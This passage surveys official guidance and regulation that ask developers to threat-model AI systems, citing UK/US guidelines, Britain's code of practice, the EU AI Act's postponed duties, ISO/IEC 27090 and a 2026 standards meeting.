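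Official bodies increasingly ask for such reviews, usually without prescribing a method. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the British and American cyber security agencies and their partners, tells developers to model the threats to their systems. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks for threat modelling that covers attacks such as data poisoning. The European Union's AI Act will legally require makers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect it against attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An international standard on security threats to AI, ISO/IEC 27090, was still a final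 draft when Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz designed their tool's reports around it. Goldman (2026), in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*, describes an April 2026 meeting where several standards bodies tried to coordinate their overlapping advice, and found little agreement on where a company should start.
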